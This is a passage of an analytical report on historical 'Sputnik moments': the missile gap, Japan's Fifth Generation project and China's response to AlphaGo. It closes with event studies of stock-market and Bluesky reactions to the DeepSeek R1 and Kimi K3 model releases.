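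Missile programmes also predated the alarm. Eisenhower had given them top priority after an earlier committee under Killian reported on them. In response to Sputnik, Washington expanded them, beginning or accelerating about a dozen nuclear strike programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by two former agency analysts. Eisenhower's next budget raised military spending, partly funded by cuts to hospitals and urban development.

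The rush also did immediate damage. The Navy had planned to make its first full attempt at orbit on the seventh of a dozen test launches. After the second Sputnik, officials let an earlier, televised test become the American response to the Soviets. On 6 December 1957 the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded. The Army team under Wernher von Braun, which Washington had for years told not to pursue satellites, put one into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than three months after receiving its orders.

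### The missile gap

Americans feared Sputnik mostly because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. In August 1957 the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the satellite made the announcement believable. The "missile gap" was the claim that the Soviets would soon have many more of these missiles than the United States.

The first official forecast was of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new heavy bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. By 1956 the intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found endings such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built in batches of five,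 not ten, so the forecast was about double what it should have been.

Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Sputnik then let the analysts avoid rethinking their picture of Soviet aims. They replaced their forecast of Soviet bombers with a forecast of the same number of missiles. In November 1957 they predicted 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash programme. If Kaplan is right, the shock affected the expert assessment as well as the headlines. The CIA's draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) comes close to agreeing. It blames the Soviet surge's influence on everyone, including "estimators", and concedes only that the agency's forecasts contributed.

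By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six of these missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many more tests. A committee looked into this and found no evidence of them. Lanphier then argued that a country with six tests could not have 100 missiles ready in a year or two, as forecast, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. He thought this showed that the test count was wrong. The error was in the forecast, as Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded over the following months.

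In February 1960 the agencies published lower figures, though still far too high. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts, later compared them with the number of launchers that existed:

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

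The Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, which was the most accurate estimate available, though still more than ten times too high. Few people took it seriously, because the two services competed with the Air Force for money and would gain from a small Soviet threat, while the Air Force would gain from a large one. Readers could have discounted both sides' estimates for self-interest, but almost nobody outside the government saw the full range. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against what they thought was a cautious case of 150 to 250 Soviet missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

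Satellite photographs settled the matter. In February 1958, four months after Sputnik, Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. By then the United States had been ahead for months, and probably since 1959. America's allies had more to worry about, because the agencies also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

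The supposed missile gap featured heavily in the 1960 presidential campaign and may have helped to decide it. Symington and other Democrats, who heard mainly the Air Force's figures, accused Eisenhower of endangering the country to save money, and John F. Kennedy made the charge a campaign theme. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed Kennedy and Johnson on the differing estimates in July, but Kennedy kept using the claim. CHISE's *Missile gap*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that historians debate whether he ignored the truth because the issue was so useful. He could reasonably have believed in a gap after a briefing that summer, since Dulles still favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1963 in August 1960. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build the missiles.

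### What the spending achieved

Supporters of a new Apollo programme for AI tend to assume that the old one made America richer. Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this in *Moonshot* for American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. They used declassified CIA documents to identify technologies that mattered in the space rivalry, then found the counties that had specialised in them before the race began. Those counties received a windfall for reasons that had little to do with their later prospects. Simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts could have been misleading, because NASA might have chosen places that were going to thrive anyway.

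NASA contractors' research raised output, employment and investment in space-related industries. Workers moved towards the jobs, but too few moved for the national effect to differ much from the local one. The economic effects were modest, and according to the American Economic Association's summary, the spending did not bring long-term gains in productivity. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were still real. The study does not assess whether the space race was worth its cost, and a programme can be good value as diplomacy or science without being good industrial policy.

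It took a second shock and a different president to start the moon programme, although Rampell's history runs straight from Sputnik to Apollo. Eisenhower told his cabinet he would like to know what was on the far side of the moon, but "I won't pay to find out this year". Kennedy committed to the programme in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviets had put the first man into orbit. The programme cost about $25 billion.

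The education act is harder to justify by the threat that Congress cited. Fellowships lasted up to three years, so the earliest holders could have finished around 1962, after Washington had learned that there was no missile gap. The act's supporters had better, longstanding reasons. Baby-boom children were crowding the schools, and Elliott wanted poorer students to be able to go to college. According to Astronomy, scientists already wanted schools to teach experiment and data analysis instead of how refrigerators work. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, a paper on the act's origins, shows that the administration was also working on scientific training and unequal schooling before the launch. The satellite had little to do with these aims, but anyone who thinks they were good can regard the act as correcting neglect. ARPA's best-known achievement,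 a computer network that grew into the internet, also had nothing to do with Soviet rockets.

The alarm best justified Corona, the spy satellite program. The United States couldn't judge the threat from Soviet missiles without knowing how many there were, and after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, satellites were the only safe way to find out. Measures to protect American bombers also made sense given the forecasts of the time. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had proposed some of them before Sputnik, and the Air Force adopted the ones that suited its budget. It dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air, which strengthened the case for buying more, but it refused to put them in hardened shelters.

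The weapons programmes are the hardest part of the response to justify. Some increase was a reasonable precaution in 1957, given an official forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. But officials kept a dozen programmes going at once while the evidence for that forecast weakened, and they had no basis for choosing which to keep until the September 1961 estimate. Given what they could have known at the time, the spending looks more like an overreaction with each year that passed.

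### Good judgement or too little, too late?

Historians have judged Eisenhower more favourably than his contemporaries did. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* argues that events showed Eisenhower was right to refuse extreme measures. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose calls his calm "one of his finest hours" and says it saved the country billions. Both accept that he spent more than he wanted to. He thought the rise in defence spending was unnecessary and was uneasy about a federal role in schools, but he agreed to both to head off larger proposals. Daugbjerg and McConnell might call these concessions proportionate politics.

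Critics say Eisenhower misread what the satellite meant to people. NASA's history calls this his greatest error of the crisis, and Divine faults him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Some of his own officials saw the danger early. At the council meeting of 10 October, his adviser Arthur Larson asked whether the country should plan to achieve the next great breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not try to outdo the Russians in every branch of science. This was sound, but Larson had asked only about the next few breakthroughs.

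Eisenhower knew somewhat less about Soviet missiles than *American Heritage* suggests when it portrays him as having learned from U-2 photographs that the Soviets were far behind. Bird and Bird point out that the flights never established how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and that Eisenhower himself stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. But he did have good reason to doubt the forecasts. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old estimates depended on false production rates and a factory the Soviets had never built. After that, Eisenhower resisted claims of a missile gap with more confidence. This was good judgement based on the forecasters' record, and the charge that he underreacted holds mainly for what he told the public. He could not reveal the U-2, but he might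 have explained the bomber mistake.

### How an AI release differs

The Soviet rocket belonged to a secret military programme, so the United States could not examine it and took almost four years to learn how few of the missiles the Soviet Union had. DeepSeek is a private company, and because it published R1's weights, outsiders could test the model within days. A dispute about what such a model can do need not last as long as the dispute over the missile gap did. But the company's chips and total spending remained private, and estimates of those can go wrong as the missile estimates did, with self-interested analysts guessing at what they cannot observe.

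Huw Roberts's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI soon after DeepSeek released R1, finds few meaningful parallels between R1 and Sputnik beyond the media attention. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and Chinese companies were short of advanced chips. Roberts reserves the label for an event that shows China has surpassed the United States. He thinks this could happen if Chinese companies apply cheap AI across the economy more successfully, or succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. The wide use of cheap AI would show up slowly in productivity figures, without a single event like a launch to cause alarm.

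Sputnik only partly meets Roberts's definition. The Soviets had the stronger rockets in 1957, but *Eisenhower for Our Time* explains that they needed the power because they could not make small instruments or light metals, and that their guidance systems were worse. In The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, the entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues that America was "fundamentally lagging" then and is not now. He still wants to use the response to Sputnik as a blueprint, including an "Apollo Program for AI", which seems inconsistent with his claim that the country isn't behind.

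A rival's success is also easier to benefit from in AI than it was in rocketry. Sputnik gave Washington a useful legal precedent, but American engineers could not take the Soviet booster apart and use it. When a Chinese company publishes a model, its American competitors can study the methods and run them on more and better chips.

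## Japan's Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo as later "Sputnik moments"

Twenty-four years after Sputnik, Japan, a US ally, alarmed American technologists. In October 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in Tokyo to present its plan for a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations had differed mainly in their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The new machines would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, with many processors working on a problem at once. Multinational Monitor (1984) listed understanding the human voice among the project's aims.

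The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project began in 1982 and lasted eleven years. According to the project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the ministry divided it into three stages and set the plan and budget for each based on earlier results. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) put the total at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

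The planners had consulted foreign experts, including Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist by applying a long list of rules. Feigenbaum gave an invited speech in Tokyo, praised the project and called for more international collaboration. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan meant to dominate a new "knowledge industry" and could reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

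Garvey thinks Feigenbaum used the threat to win back the funding that AI lost in the 1970s, when researchers failed to deliver the thinking machines they had promised. Feigenbaum stood to gain, because the Japanese had loosely based their project on his speciality and an American response would fund more work in it. He may also have been sincere, since he could admire the project and still fear its success. Garvey has a stronger case that the project was basic research, with no plans for commercial products. The AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in 1983 that American researchers had said 25 years earlier that nearly the same things were within reach.

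Still, there were grounds for alarm. Japanese companies had overtaken American memory chip makers within a decade and had badly hurt American carmakers. A member of Congress who knew only that much could reasonably expect computers to be next.

### How DARPA used the alarm

Robert Kahn ran the computing office of DARPA, the agency that the Eisenhower administration had created as ARPA after Sputnik. He believed that cuts in the 1970s had left American computer research underfunded, and he wanted hundreds of millions of dollars for work on chips, computer design and AI. He proposed this to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its Fifth Generation plan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of what followed.

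Cooper concluded that the Japanese project was no major threat to the United States but would be a good way to get money from Congress. He and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had made the trip to gather material for that argument. Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

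Others were truly worried, including Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, and Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the two men who designed the programme and sold it to Congress had the least faith in their most effective argument for it. Eisenhower had also known that a threat was smaller than the public believed, but he used that knowledge to hold spending down.

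Cooper gave the armed forces different reasons. The executive summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) justified the programme by military need and did not mention Japan. DARPA proposed three showpieces: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles at sea. It asked for $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Ronald Reagan signed the first year's funding into law on 8 December 1983.

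A Pentagon advisory panel endorsed Strategic Computing a year later, when the programme was well under way. Two members dissented. One, the software engineer Frederick Brooks, thought DARPA was favouring "the glamorous and speculative" over what was achievable, and feared it would waste a generation of bright young scientists. He recommended powerful small computers, which commercial competition was already improving. The industry did move towards such machines, though the programme did not lead the shift.

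### Other responses and their cost

American companies had acted before Congress did. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which rival companies shared the cost and results of research. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. *Multinational Monitor* reported that MCC would concentrate on the areas Japan had targeted, which meant that Japan was partly setting the consortium's research agenda.

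MCC also showed that antitrust law could discourage joint research. By one account, IBM and AT&T stayed out because they feared the antitrust authorities, who had recently investigated both. In 1984 Congress cut companies' liability for damages over joint research by two-thirds, and by 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered under the new rules. This may have been the wisest American measure of the period, because it cost the Treasury almost nothing and would have been worth doing even without the Japanese project.

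Britain and the European Community sent delegations to the Tokyo conference. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, they concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990, and the European Community set up the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT). Garvey instead traces ESPRIT to the size of DARPA's budget. Treleaven's account fits the dates better, since the Europeans were in Tokyo two years before DARPA published its plan, but American spending probably strengthened the case for ESPRIT.

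The table gives the sums reported by Ishikawa, Roland and Garvey, in dollars of the time.

| Programme | Period | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–1993 | $417 million |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion |
| MCC (private companies) | 1983–1991 | $300 million |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT, European Community | first five years | $1.5 billion |

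The responses to Japan's Fifth Generation project together cost about $3.3 billion, nearly eight times as much as the project itself. The comparison is rough because the programmes covered more than AI and governments would have funded some of the work anyway.

### What Japan and its rivals got for the money

The Japanese engineers built what they had set out to build. *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes machines with about 1,000 processors, on which some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. One program, a theorem prover, settled open problems in a branch of algebra. But the major software ran only on these special machines, and by the end of the project other manufacturers had begun to sell general-purpose parallel computers. A MITI-appointed committee praised the research but found it too far from the market's needs for companies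 to sell within a few years. The ministry gave the software away and paid for a two-year follow-on to rewrite it for ordinary machines. The annual budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, estimated that the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", but he expected it to be large in the long run and thought it unfair to judge basic research this way so soon. Another reviewer, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought the organisers had fixed the phases, milestones and hardware too far in advance for such an uncertain subject. The stages may have let them adjust the work, but not abandon the special machines when cheaper ones caught up. The clearest benefit was the training of engineers. A *New York Times* article of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported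 that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of them in advanced computer science.

Strategic Computing fared much the same. DARPA never got the thinking machine it had promised, and it cancelled both the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, which Feigenbaum had promoted, were among the greatest disappointments because nobody could build one that worked across different tasks. Speech recognition and programs for handling ordinary language met or beat their targets, and the Navy got two usable planning systems. A logistics program called DART reportedly repaid, through its use in the 1991 Gulf War, everything the programme had spent on AI. The agency also backed computers that linked hundreds or thousands of processors, which proved very fast but very hard to program. Thinking Machines, one of the two companies it favoured most, filed for bankruptcy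 in 1994.

Roland judges that DARPA spent the money more effectively than most government research programmes do. He notes that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. That doesn't show the response was needed, since Japan was already on the wrong path before the United States mobilised. Many of the useful results, such as speech recognition and better equipment for university laboratories, came from broad support for research, much as Kahn had wanted. Of the three showpieces that Cooper had insisted on to win votes, only the battle management system succeeded.

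In Europe the gains were mostly organisational. The European delegations had been right about how Japan organised research, though they misjudged where it would lead. Treleaven reports that European companies and universities had little contact before 1981, even within one country, and that joint research then became the normal form of government-funded work. He wrote that his own university had come to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven benefited from these programmes, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but companies and universities did keep working together after the fear of Japan had faded.

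No government appears to have cut its programme because the Japanese threat had shrunk. The European Community kept ESPRIT going until 1998. Strategic Computing's funding was cut in 1986 and 1987, but because of a general law to reduce the federal deficit. By the late 1980s DARPA knew the programme would miss its goals, and it shifted its effort to fast scientific computing without telling Congress that the original plan had failed. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked for an account of the $1 billion. Roland recommends that lawmakers require a post-mortem for projects on this scale. Japan, by contrast, invited foreign scientists to judge its project in public, and Garvey observes that American computer scientists called it a failure without holding their own programmes to the same standard.

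### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In the next candidate for a Sputnik moment, an Asian government reacted to a Western program. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was built by DeepMind, a London company that Google owned. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for China to catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

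Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google in China, made the best-known case for the label in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He called the match against Ke Jie China's Sputnik moment and pointed out that the plan followed less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told *The New York Times* that AlphaGo's victories had helped persuade politicians to invest. The armed forces were also interested, as *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described six weeks before the plan appeared.

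This evidence is thinner than the number of articles repeating it suggests. CNAS (2017) published an article comparing AlphaGo's effect on China to Sputnik's on the United States, and Quartz and Axios gave similar accounts. All three relied on the same *New York Times* report, and their claims about the influence on politicians came from two unnamed professors cited in it. The professors also claimed less than Lee did. According to Quartz, they said the defeats played a role in the government's ambitions.

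The short interval between the Ke Jie match and the plan, which impresses Lee, is evidence against his account. The plan covers voice recognition, deep-sea and Arctic robots and military security, and sets goals for thirteen years ahead. A government is unlikely to draft and agree on such a document in under two months, so the match against Ke Jie probably did not prompt it. The match against Lee Sedol, sixteen months before the plan, could have prompted it.

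Beijing had taken up AI even before that match. In July 2015 the State Council named AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy for bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved on 16 March 2016, the day after the match ended, already included AI among the technologies in which China should seek breakthroughs. Four government bodies issued a three-year action plan for AI that May. An introduction to an extract from Lee's book, published by the Asia Society, also says that AI had been part of China's national strategy for years.

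Specialists in Chinese policy mostly attribute the 2017 plan to how Beijing governs. Rogier Creemers titled his section of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues) "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, saw the science ministry reasserting itself over experts at the national academies, which implies that officials and scientists were already competing for control of the subject. He also noted that Chinese companies had made AI a priority on their own. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, found that investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar terms. The "Sputnik moment" label suited both, and Lee's own firm invests in Chinese start-ups.

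The dates fit the hypothesis that shocks revive existing proposals, with AlphaGo speeding up the process. The matches may well explain why the State Council gave AI its own plan instead of including it in a list of eleven, but there is little evidence that they explain why China wanted to lead in AI.

The plan's cost is hard to estimate because the State Council did not publish a total budget. It did set targets for the size of the AI industry, including core output of more than one trillion yuan by 2030. Lee reports that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors for the first time, and he presents this as a response to the government's call. But the plan came out more than halfway through the year, so some of the investment must have had other causes. Lee also describes founders who were "simply rebranding" their companies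 to benefit from the boom. This rebranding added nothing to China's abilities.

### Announcements and demonstrations

The Chinese judged their rival more accurately than the Americans had judged Japan. They were responding to a program that DeepMind had already built, whose games anyone could replay, whereas the Americans had responded to MITI's announcement of what it hoped to build in ten years. Under the rule that the invented official applied to a Chinese model's test scores, an announcement should barely change an estimate, because a government can promise to lead in a technology whether or not it is able to. Beating the world's best player is much stronger evidence, though only of the ability on display. AlphaGo's success did point to something general, because the program had learned from data and from playing against itself rather than from rules written by experts, and that kind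 of machine learning went on to drive the field.

China's spending also seems to have produced better results, although the credit is hard to assign. China's surprise at ChatGPT in late 2022 suggests that it had not caught up in language models by 2020. By early 2025, as Abiri's figures showed, its best models had nearly closed the gap on public tests. But a hedge fund, not the state plan, financed DeepSeek. Nobody has separated what the plan contributed from what companies would have done anyway, and the same doubt applies to Strategic Computing.

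The plan then alarmed Americans. Axios reported it under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.", and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to its publication. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the Fifth Generation episode the first such race and draws lessons from it for the current one, though he had written in 2018 that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, might have some substance.

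## How markets and public attention reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Daily share prices are available from around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, and for R1 there are also counts of internet searches and hourly records of social media posts. Researchers can use these data to compare the date a fact became public with the date people acted on it. Nobody could measure, day by day, how alarmed Americans were about Japan's Fifth Generation computers.

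### Two falls of the same size

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved after the two releases. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, chose each event window based on when market commentators thought prices had moved. The window for R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, runs from 24 to 27 January. The window for K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, runs from 15 to 17 July. Each figure is the change in closing price from the first day of the window to the last. Since 24 January was a Friday, the R1 figures cover one day of trading and the K3 figures cover two.

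| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chipmakers) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

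The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. Taboga's explanation for R1 is that investors sold shares in companies that supply computing power because the world might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, the nearest comparable model. DeepSeek also said it had trained its models very cheaply.

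Investors also sold shares in power companies. On 27 January the American producers Vistra and Constellation Energy fell by more than 28 per cent and nearly 21 per cent respectively (Good, 2025, for S&P Global). Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* notes that utility shares had returned roughly 40 per cent over the previous year, against about 27 per cent for the whole market, partly because investors expected data centres to need so much power. Power companies have no stake in whether the best AI model is American or Chinese, so the fall in their shares is good evidence that investors were worried about the demand for computing.

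K3 did not come with a similar claim about cost. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that much of the saving disappeared. One standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run with K3, only 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. In Taboga's reading, investors learned of one more credible supplier at roughly the existing price, which was worst for companies that sell little besides models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build good open-weight models, but they have other businesses, and their shares hardly fell.

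This explanation fits most of the table, though it fits Zhipu least well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much as K3 to run through the same tests. But it had been the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, and losing that position may be enough to explain Zhipu's fall. Zhipu and MiniMax have no figures for January 2025, so nobody can say whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Some of the contrast between the two episodes may only reflect which companies investors could trade.

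Taboga warns that the returns are not estimates of what the releases caused, because companies were reporting quarterly earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares as a whole, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news could have deepened the price falls or offset part of a release's effect, so the falls are not an upper limit on that effect either. A TechTimes headline that Taboga cites nevertheless blamed K3 for a $3.3 trillion drop in the value of chip stocks.

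The choice of windows is also a problem. Taboga began the R1 window at the close of 24 January because prices fell on the next trading day, which guaranteed that the analysis would find a fall. R1 had already been available for four trading days by then, and any account of the market's response should include them.

### A week between the release and the alarm

The best-known figure, V3's training cost, appeared even earlier, in a DeepSeek paper dated 27 December 2024. Investors could have read it a month before they sold Nvidia. Analysts later disputed how much the figure left out.

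R1 itself drew more notice. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tracked American Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on 20 January, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Searches declined after their peak, but downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, kept rising.

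*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) shows in more detail who noticed DeepSeek on the social network Bluesky, and when. The study used starter packs, which are lists of accounts that members recommend on a theme, to identify six groups of users interested in AI and eleven from academic disciplines. It mapped who followed whom and searched everyone's posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for the name DeepSeek.

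They then borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. A user counts as "susceptible" before posting about DeepSeek, "infected" for 24 hours after each such post, and "recovered" afterwards. A susceptible user can start posting for two reasons, which the model adds together:

rate of starting = β × (followed accounts now posting about DeepSeek) + μ

The first term represents talk that spreads from person to person. The second, μ, represents news from outside the network, such as a television bulletin. The researchers estimated how high μ rose on 27 January using only users who followed nobody then posting about DeepSeek, since those people must have heard some other way. They calculated a reproduction number, R₀, from the speed at which users fall silent, how densely a group is connected, and β. Talk introduced into a group can grow through the group's own links if R₀ is above 1, but dies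 out if R₀ is below 1 unless fresh news keeps arriving.

| Group | Users who posted | Outside response on 27 January, relative to normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI interest | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
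| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

Posts rose slightly soon after 20 January in the groups closest to the technology, but stayed flat in most others until 27 January. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data, posts then peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days later, matching the peak in Google searches. AI researchers had the smallest jump relative to normal, probably because DeepSeek was already familiar to them. The jump for economists was 342 times the usual rate, and their conversation barely sustained itself afterwards. If officials are more like economists than AI researchers, they too will have heard about R1 late and from the news.

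That comparison needs caution because starter packs favour prominent accounts, and few ministers learn about AI from Bluesky. Huynh and colleagues' model allows outside news to rise only on 27 January, so it wrongly attributes the smaller response to the release itself to conversation between users. It also counts people who return to the subject as new participants, which overstates how many took part, by a factor of 2.39 in the general-interest group. The estimates have no margins of error, so small differences in R₀ may mean nothing. The timing is more reliable because it comes from counting posts.

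According to Taboga, prices moved after outsiders had published analyses of R1 and figures on its adoption had circulated, so the delay does not prove that investors were inattentive. A careful investor might well wait a week for others to test a company's claims. But such testing would not explain why sociologists all began posting on the same Monday, 27 January. The price fall was among the main news stories about DeepSeek that day, and Huynh and colleagues chose the date partly because of it. An official who treated the headlines and share prices that day as two independent warnings would have counted much of the same alarm twice.

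Investors reacted to K3 almost immediately, although Moonshot had so far only promised to publish its weights. They had perhaps learned from R1 to watch Chinese releases. There is no comparable study of public attention to K3, but Huynh and colleagues tracked posts about five model families up to August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak, in January 2025, after which interest in it fell to a low, flat level and did not recover.

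### Other event studies of R1

Zhao's study is a stronger test than Taboga's comparison because its window runs from 21 January, the first trading day after the release, to 28 January. It also uses abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that its usual relation to the wider market doesn't predict. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent, in the same direction as Taboga's figures.

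Zhao focused mainly on companies that use AI. Of 3,474 American companies outside the AI supply business, 733 had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Their shares did about 1.2 percentage points better than the rest, after allowing for size, industry and other traits. The gain was larger for small, young and financially constrained companies, which stood to benefit most from cheaper AI. It did not reverse over the following month, as would be expected if it reflected only passing enthusiasm. Zhao found no effect when repeating the test on the days before the release, or with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI.

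Zhao puts the total gain at $200.4 billion, or 1.2 per cent of the companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion. That is probably too high, because the 1.2 per cent is an average that counts every company equally, and the effect was weaker among the large companies that make up most of the combined value. Even a much smaller total would mean that some companies gained from R1, which the coverage of Nvidia left out. Gains were larger in China. Of 925 listed Chinese companies that answered a question from Zhao, 23.2 per cent had already deployed DeepSeek and another 31.6 per cent planned to.

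*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 release dates of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Around these dates, the shares most sensitive to AI did better on average than the least sensitive. New models were usually good news for AI companies, but R1 was an exception. Its calendar lists R1 twice, on 20 January and again on 27 January as its "market recognition". The study includes the second date because prices fell that day, so that date has the same weakness as Taboga's window.

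### What happened to the demand for computing

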